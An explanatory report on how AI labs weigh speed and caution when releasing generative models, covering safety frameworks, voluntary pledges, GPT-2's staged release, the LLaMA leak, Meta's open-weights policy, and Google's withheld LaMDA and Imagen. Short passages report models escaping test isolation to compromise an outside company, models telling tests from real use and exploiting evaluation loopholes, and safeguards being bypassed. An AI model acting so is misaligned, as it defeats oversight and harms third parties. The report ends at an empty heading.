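# Speed and Caution in Releasing Generative AI at Large Labs

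## What a release decision is, who makes it and what the documents promise

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, computer code or other material. A few companies train the most capable ones. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google builds the Gemini models through its research arm Google DeepMind, Anthropic makes Claude, and Meta became known for its Llama models. Microsoft trains its own models and has also built products on OpenAI's. A release decision is a company's choice about whether to make a model, or the research behind it, available, and if so when, to whom and with what safeguards. The five companies compete for users, and each has published principles or safety policies that bear on these decisions.

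### Between secrecy and open weights

People often sort models into open and closed. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues called this a false dichotomy in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had already laid out six levels of access, from fully closed, through staged, hosted and cloud access, to downloadable and fully open. For the large labs the practical choices look roughly like this:

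| Option | Who gets what | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper without the model | Anyone can read about the method; only the company can run the model | It keeps the model, but cannot recall the ideas |
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems use the model | Yes, apart from whatever the model has already done |
| Restricted access | Vetted users get the model, or its riskiest abilities | Yes, user by user |
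| Staged release | Access widens in steps, by model size or group of users, while the company watches for harm | Yes, while the company hosts the model; no, for any size whose weights it has published |
| Public product | Anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface | Yes, at a cost in customers and reputation |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model's parameters, then run and alter it | No |

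Whether a release can be reversed depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on. The researcher Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for arrangements in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke access, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea.

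A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up all three powers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science for governments, describes attempts to build protection into the weights so that a downloaded model would resist harmful changes. Other researchers undid such protection by fine-tuning the model (giving it a short extra round of training) on fewer than 100 examples. Modified open-weight image generators have also become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The report also describes benefits of open weights for research, access and transparency, and these benefits, like the risks, are permanent.

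Internal deployment is usually safe, but a model can do damage outside a company before anyone decides to launch it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes an incident in which the company's models got around the controls isolating them during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

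### From training to launch

OpenAI has published its release procedure in some detail, so a hypothetical new OpenAI model can illustrate the steps reasonably well. The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two levels of ability in each, High and Critical.

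A release can be delayed as early as training. If a model still in development reaches a Critical level, meaning roughly that it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. By September 2026, the company wanted more than this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any lab continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

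Staff often get a model before customers do. If a model has High cyber abilities, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before using it internally on a large scale. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly announced in September 2025 that it was extending its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities.

OpenAI next tests for dangerous capabilities, using automated evaluations with pass marks fixed in advance. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker would try to get past the refusals. It treats the scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. If they look worrying or unclear, the company can order a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies, which takes time. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities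 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Astra later became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

Red-teaming means paying people to make the model misbehave. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to successive snapshots of the model over several months. A company in a hurry can shorten this step without dropping it, and an outsider who learns only that red-teaming took place can't tell whether it was shortened.

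The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It receives one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, including the risk that remains once they are in place. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The last two can delay a launch, though under the framework the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership, which also answers for revenue, then approves or rejects the recommendation. At Google, a corporate governance body reviews the safety case for a model with critical capabilities, and Google DeepMind (2025) promised in February 2025 to make such a model generally available only if that body approved.

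OpenAI's board, which sits above the executives, has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees release decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) interprets the committee's mandate as including, at least on paper, the power to halt a release. A board has little chance to use such a power if it learns of a launch late.

The system card, which Google calls a model card, comes last. It is the public document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it delays a launch only if the company makes publication a condition of launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the use of such cards across the industry as uneven.

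### Four kinds of document

General principles make the fewest promises that anyone could check. Google (2026) describes expert reviews before each AI launch, "guided by our AI Principles", and a gradual expansion across languages and regions. Such principles shape discussion inside the company, but they rarely specify a test result that would stop a launch, so it is hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken them.

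A safety framework is more specific. The company names dangerous abilities, sets capability thresholds and makes if-then commitments, which state what safeguards must be in place before the company proceeds with a model that has a given ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have a framework, including all five companies named above. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the text. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause. OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection,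 provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

In a joint voluntary pledge, several companies sign the same text, usually with a government as host. This makes their commitments easier to compare and more embarrassing to abandon, but there is no penalty for breaking them.

More recently, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice, have begun requiring large developers to document how they handle severe risks. OpenAI wrote a separate document for these duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework is much higher, with severe harm starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.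 However, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law's requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself judges whether a model meets that standard.

### The wording of the two pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Under the White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for all major public releases within scope, covering misuse, societal risks and national security. They also committed to reporting publicly on each significant new model they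 release, if it is "within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and what adversarial testing found.

The promise depends heavily on what counts as "within scope". Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company could therefore release a model that only matched GPT-4 without having to report on it. It is also unclear whether the frontier stays at its July 2023 level or moves with each new release, in which case the commitments would cover only models more powerful than any already released.

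The text sets no deadline for the reports and has no clause on what a company must do when a test goes badly, although its preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before introducing them. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted at the time that the announcement did not cover open-sourcing or principles for release decisions, and PBS reported that it did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

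The Seoul commitments of May 2024 fill part of that gap. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations signed at first, including the five companies covered here. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

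That is a much stronger promise than the one from 2023, though each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input. The transparency clause is looser than the old reporting pledge. The companies promise to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. Trusted actors, such as the companies' home governments, should still get the details that the public does not. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

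### Speed and caution

One argument for speed is that if a model helps doctors, scientists or students, they lose out with each month of delay, even if nobody can identify a victim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe useful applications in healthcare, research and education, and report that leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that defenders have only a brief window to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities, in which case waiting can be more dangerous than releasing.

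Release also reveals faults that testing misses, because millions of customers will try things in a week that a hundred testers would not. A company that frequently releases modest models can make its mistakes while they are still small. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and listed it among the foundations of its framework when it reported on its summit pledges (OpenAI, 2025). Influence is another reason to release. The lab with the best model has the revenue, the researchers, the attention of legislators and the strongest systems for studying safety. If it holds back alone, a less careful rival may release a similar model a few months later with weaker safeguards, leaving the public little better off.

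The case for caution starts from harms that a patch cannot undo, such as an epidemic or the publication of a model's weights. OpenAI partly concedes this in a footnote to its own framework, writing that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred if the risks are new to the world. Testing is also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before launch. Safeguards can also be bypassed. In figures that developers reported up to mid-2025, attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. A launch also affects what rivals do. Under a competitor clause, one company's haste becomes a permitted reason for another to lower its safeguards. Every lab can make the influence argument, and if all of them act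 on it, none will slow down.

Learning from use is a good argument for release when faults are common, minor and fixable, as most faults in a hosted chatbot are. It is a poor argument when the risk is a rare catastrophe, and poorer still for open weights, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the faulty one. The influence argument is harder to judge because it depends on a prediction that a careful lab, once ahead, will use its lead to proceed carefully, which only the lab's later conduct can confirm.

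### What staff accounts are worth

The documents set out how the companies should make release decisions, but outsiders often depend on current or former employees to learn what happened.

Colleagues can publicly contradict a signed post that the writer marks as a personal view. Such a post is good evidence of what the writer thinks, but weaker evidence of why the company acted, because the writer may not have been present for the decision, still owes the employer confidentiality and may hold its shares. OpenAI's framework lets any employee request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so even a well-informed colleague may have read little more than a summary. A named person may also be speaking for the company. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model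 "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted this from a company statement, so it is part of the company's own account.

Anonymous sources can tell a reporter things they would be fired for saying openly. The reporter usually knows who they are and can look for a second source, but readers cannjudge their position or their grudges. Such accounts deserve more trust when several people give the same dates, durations or documents, and less when they describe a mood. It also matters how many steps separate the reader from the original source. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. This supports the claim that Altman raised the idea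 with staff, but does not establish that OpenAI had a plan.

People who resign over safety give up a salary, which is a reason to take them seriously. Some still hold shares or have signed agreements that limit what they can say. Their direct knowledge of the lab ends when they leave, and they are a skewed sample because employees who are satisfied with the lab's approach to safety don't resign over it.

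Witnesses in court speak under oath, face cross-examination and risk punishment for lying, so testimony is usually the best of the four for establishing who knew what and when. But witnesses may be recalling events from years before, they answer only the questions lawyers ask, and some have a stake in who wins. When a lawsuit also forces the disclosure of emails from the time, the emails are often better evidence.

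## OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA: two ways to release a research model

In April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research lab, OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of principles about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

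In the same document OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge, arguing that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It therefore promised to lead the field, avoid a race and publish less as the risks grew, but gave no test for when the risks had grown enough to do so. A comparison by index.vn (2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published in 2026 as a reversal of the Charter's position on competition with rival labs.

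### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI first applied the publishing clause ten months later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more, but it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

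OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released a technical paper and a model about 8% of the size. It feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

Seven people signed the announcement, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They called the decision an experiment and said they were "not sure that it is the right decision today", expressing more doubt than most later release announcements do. They expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

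The February post gave no schedule of stages and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, a change MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its earlier stance. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents February as the first stage, which makes the history look more orderly than it was.

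| 2019 | Size released | OpenAI's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with a weak version while the stronger ones stayed private |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but well short of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse, a range of useful applications, and discussions with partners and other labs |
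| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August model, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

Each wait had a somewhat different purpose. Between February and May, OpenAI was mainly watching how people used the small model and how quickly others were catching up. In May it gave the larger models to outside partners and published about 250,000 sample outputs per model and setting so that anyone could work on detection. It then waited for early results. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change the plan. It did not specify how bad either would have to be.

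The four partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Each signed a non-commercial agreement, used a controlled interface to the larger models, or both.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave each size of the model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real newspaper. In August, OpenAI announced the release of the next model and wrote in the same post that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

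The follow-up study replaced hand-picking with a script, which is closer to how a propagandist would work at scale. Readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's output at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million model, and OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to release the full model.

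This reasoning is flawed because OpenAI compared the full model with one it had released three months earlier, which made the step look small. A lab that judges each stage only against the previous one can end up releasing a much more capable model without any single step looking dangerous. A comparison with a world that had only the February model would have been more informative.

A simple classifier identified text from the smallest GPT-2 model with 88% accuracy and from the full model with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, built on a different language model, reached about 95%. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. At 95%, if errors fell evenly on human and machine text, a platform that scanned a million human posts would wrongly flag about 50,000. OpenAI judged 95% too low for a detector to work alone, but released the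 detector anyway to help researchers, accepting that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and that these discussions had declined by mid-May. The monitoring provided useful evidence about amateurs and spammers but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, very little about states and organised criminals, who do not plan in public. Middlebury's researchers showed that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and obtaining consistent propaganda for each ideology.

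### The argument over withholding it

Some critics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish from outside, but its own monitoring partly supports the criticism of the announcement's effects. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early discussion of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement.

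Others objected on behalf of open science. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described the decision as the end of the lab's "love affair with open source". A post on the fast.ai website, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but did not say whether OpenAI should have released the model. The developers of GROVER, a similar model for generating fake news, argued that releasing generators would help defenders, because their largest model detected GROVER text with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's experiments weakened that argument, since a model that could not generate text was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

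The most damaging objection to withholding GPT-2 was that it could not work for long. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication that month, partly to show how feasible it was. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its plan, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

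The main reply to the critics was that the field should practise a norm on a model of modest risk before a dangerous one arrived. People often brought up this rehearsal again in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. An outsider made a related defence in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

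GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, but that does not defeat the rehearsal argument, which should be judged by whether the practice improved anything. To some extent it did. GROVER's developers and the company Hugging Face took a similarly cautious approach, and OpenAI published a template for sharing unreleased models and a model card, an early document similar to today's system cards. But OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2, even though its decisions partly depended on this.

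OpenAI had also chosen who could examine the model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors in a staged release may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets it. Irene Solaiman, the 2019 report's lead author, had left OpenAI by the time she wrote a 2023 paper on release methods. In it, she noted that some researchers still recommended staging, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks or months, sometimes years. A company under commercial pressure would find a nine-month delay much harder to accept than OpenAI did in 2019.

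### Meta puts openness first

Unlike OpenAI, Meta presumed that it should release a model unless it could justify withholding it. Its research lab, FAIR, had published papers, code and models since 2013, and its researchers generally saw openness as the way to find faults and spread benefits.

On 15 November 2022 Meta and its Papers with Code team released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks, encyclopedia entries and other texts. Meta promoted the public demo as able to summarise research and write scientific articles, though the demo carried warnings that the model could make things up. Scientists quickly got it to produce invented papers attributed to real authors and an encyclopedia article that presented a history of bears in space as fact. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reported answers that were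 wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta took the demo down after about three days.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica on his Twitter account. He had compared it to driver assistance, saying it made writing a paper easier without doing it for you. When the demo went offline, he complained that people could no longer have some fun by "casually misusing it". His defence only partly answers the criticism, because Galactica also fabricated references in response to ordinary requests, which is a fault in the product. Some testers were certainly trying to embarrass the model, though, and a few silly prompts prove little about its value to a careful scientist. A year later Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, gave a less defiant personal account. He wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released the demo without checks, using a base model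 (one not further trained to behave as an assistant).

Meta was more guarded when it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the paper but gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said it wanted to maintain integrity and prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

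The leak gave LLaMA to people who had never agreed to Meta's access conditions, and rejected applicants could now get the same files elsewhere. As with any published weights, Meta could neither revoke copies nor monitor their use. It sent takedown requests, which can remove links and repositories but not downloaded copies. Within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers soon showed that a small team could fine-tune it to follow instructions for less than $600.

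Weights are also hard to keep secret once many people have them. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1-in-200 chance of leaking them. With four recipients, as in OpenAI's partnerships, the chance of at least one leak is about 2%. With 500 it is about 92%. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner made a premature release more likely. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered a hosted version, according to Solaiman's 2023 paper.

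Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. In July Meta released Llama 2 openly, for research and commercial use. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and an acceptable-use policy banned various harmful uses. Such terms restrain a company with lawyers far more than an anonymous user. It is unclear whether the leak persuaded Meta to release Llama 2 openly, but it had shown that approving applicants one by one offered little protection.

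Meta released Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but delayed the 34-billion-parameter model because, according to the paper, the company had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Although Meta was committed to openness, it treated testing as a condition of release for at least this size.

### Meta's policy on open weights in 2026

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter calling open source the path forward for AI. But a year later he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, without its weights. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, since outside developers could use it only in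 a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in an essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that safety comes from a balance of power, in which many people and companies have capable AI and check one another. He saw the most dangerous scenario as "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", which implies that it had paused such releases and would not open every model. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that on the same day Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests that Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum after falling short of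 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta released newer models before keeping that promise. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it announced a stronger series in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered it through an API, but again had not decided at launch whether to open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Three days later Meta released the promised weights as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the August model.

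Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, then stated the policy more plainly than the essay had. He said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson sees a contrast with Zuckerberg's warnings about labs that keep their best models secret. The two positions are strictly compatible, because Meta sells access to Muse Wonder. But Meta can cut off customers who reach a model through its interface, so this kind of access supports only a weak balance of power.

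Meta's procedure for releasing a model openly is now more formal than it was for LLaMA. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats open release as one of several kinds of deployment. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. If Meta later opens a model it had kept closed, and this materially changes the risk, it must update the published risk report. In August Zuckerberg added that the board's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

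Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and stated that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers readers to a model card for detailed results and describes a full evaluation report as "available soon". By the time outsiders could find a serious problem in that report, people would already have downloaded the model.

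### What the two companies could still reverse

Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI three chances to stop. If serious misuse had appeared in June 2019, the two smallest models would have stayed public, but OpenAI could have kept the other two private. Those chances lost value as other groups trained similar models, and they ended in November, when OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI learned a good deal about running partnerships and the limits of detection, but less about whether the full model was safe. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights private and let customers use the model through its own interface, so it could still restrict access after launch. It did not publish the weights of another general-purpose language model until 2025, after delaying that release for more safety tests.

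Meta could withdraw Galactica's demo, though the model's weights remained available to researchers. It tried to distribute LLaMA's weights while keeping control of them, but lost control within about a week. It deliberately gave up that control with Llama 2. In 2026 it can still restrict Muse Wonder, but it can't recall Muse Spark Open. Meta ran that model on its own systems for at least two months before publishing the weights, so it had some time to find faults while it could still fix them for every user. This was a form of staged release, although Meta had started from the opposite principle.

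## Google holds back LaMDA and Imagen, then launches Bard

While OpenAI and Meta were working out how to release their models, Google mostly published papers about its generative models without releasing them. It changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Google made both choices under the same AI Principles it had published in 2018.

### The 2018 Principles

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a deal under which the company supplied the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage. Google gave up the work and wrote the Principles to explain how it would use AI from then on, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*.

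Google called its AI Principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It set seven objectives: to benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, build and test AI for safety, make it accountable to people, respect their privacy, hold research to high scientific standards, and offer the results for uses that fit these aims. Google also listed four kinds of application it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

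Only the ban on overall harm could plausibly stop a chatbot or an image generator, and it has a large exception. Google can proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Google also promised to consider how widely people would use a technology, and whether it was unique or already generally available. This last consideration mattered a great deal after OpenAI launched a chatbot first.

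Six months later Google described the Principles as "intentionally high-level" and explained who would apply them. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts advised, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google had already carried out more than 100 reviews. These led it to hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service "despite potential business opportunities", as it later wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). In 2019 Google also announced an outside advisory council, but it was short-lived, according to The Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023).

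The one-page outline in Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* gives the staff reviewers formal authority to "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. They weigh benefits against harms and apply precedents much as a court would. If a decision might affect several products, the executive council makes it instead.

### Two chatbots that stayed inside Google

Google introduced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, two months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people. Raters marked down replies that seemed factually wrong, but neither measure covered safety or bias. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was "not currently releasing an external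 research demo" because of challenges with safety and bias, but that it might give researchers the model itself in the coming months.

Google also decided against a limited release of its chatbot Meena. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision in March 2023, in an article that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said the team had wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Nemade, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet Google's AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider release for various reasons over the years.

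The team enlarged the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed it at the company's annual conference in May 2021, in two prerecorded conversations in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. The technical account, *LaMDA* (2022), helps explain why a cautious company would hesitate. The largest version had 137 billion parameters and could look things up before answering. When its replies made claims about the outside world, raters could trace 73.2% of them to a known source. When the developers had LaMDA play Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not source. Its safety had improved but was still far behind that of the crowdworkers.

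The developers also admitted that most of the people who tested LaMDA by trying to provoke bad answers found common problems but missed rare ones, which might have severe consequences. They called their work "not the final version" of LaMDA and presented it as a recipe for eventually building products.

Two of the researchers wanted Google to move faster. Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer design behind modern language models, asked Google to give outside researchers access. They also tried to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month, and later asked for a public demo. People familiar with the events told the Journal that executives repeatedly turned the two researchers down, and that Pichai himself asked them to stay but didn't promise a release. They left in late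 2021 and founded Character Technologies. "We decided we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer said in an interview. In another, he said Google was reluctant because of how much a large company has to lose, compared with what it might gain, from a product that can say anything.

Google again considered releasing LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the idea once his conclusions began causing controversy inside Google. Google later fired him and said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its confidentiality rules, so he is not a neutral source. From August 2022, Google let small groups try a few narrow LaMDA demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but it still had not released a LaMDA chatbot to the general public.

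In 2020 Google blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on the harms that large language models could cause. Both were gone by February 2021. Gebru said Google had fired her, which Google denied. Google may still have been careful with its products despite treating its critics badly, but the episode left it with fewer senior people whose job was to argue for caution.

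### Imagen, published without the model

In May 2022 Google researchers presented Imagen, which generates pictures from text, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. On a standard automated measure of image quality, where lower is better, Imagen scored 7.27 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. Google released neither the code nor a public demo.

The researchers gave unusually specific reasons for not releasing Imagen. They were worried about harassment and misinformation, but wrote more about their training data. Part of it came from LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions gathered from the web, in which a recent audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They wrote that this finding informed their view that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

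The researchers also found reasons in their own tests to hold Imagen back. They asked raters whether a real photograph or an Imagen picture looked more realistic, so a score of 50% would mean that raters could not tell them apart. Raters chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time overall and 43.9% once the researchers removed prompts about people, which suggested that Imagen was worse at drawing people than other subjects. In preliminary checks, it also tended to give people lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes.

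This suggests that Google would have had to fix the data, the pictures of people and the stereotypes, but the researchers did not say how much improvement would be enough. They left a "framework for responsible externalization" to future work. Withholding Imagen did little to keep image generators from the public, since the weights of Stable Diffusion became public later that year.

### The turn in December 2022

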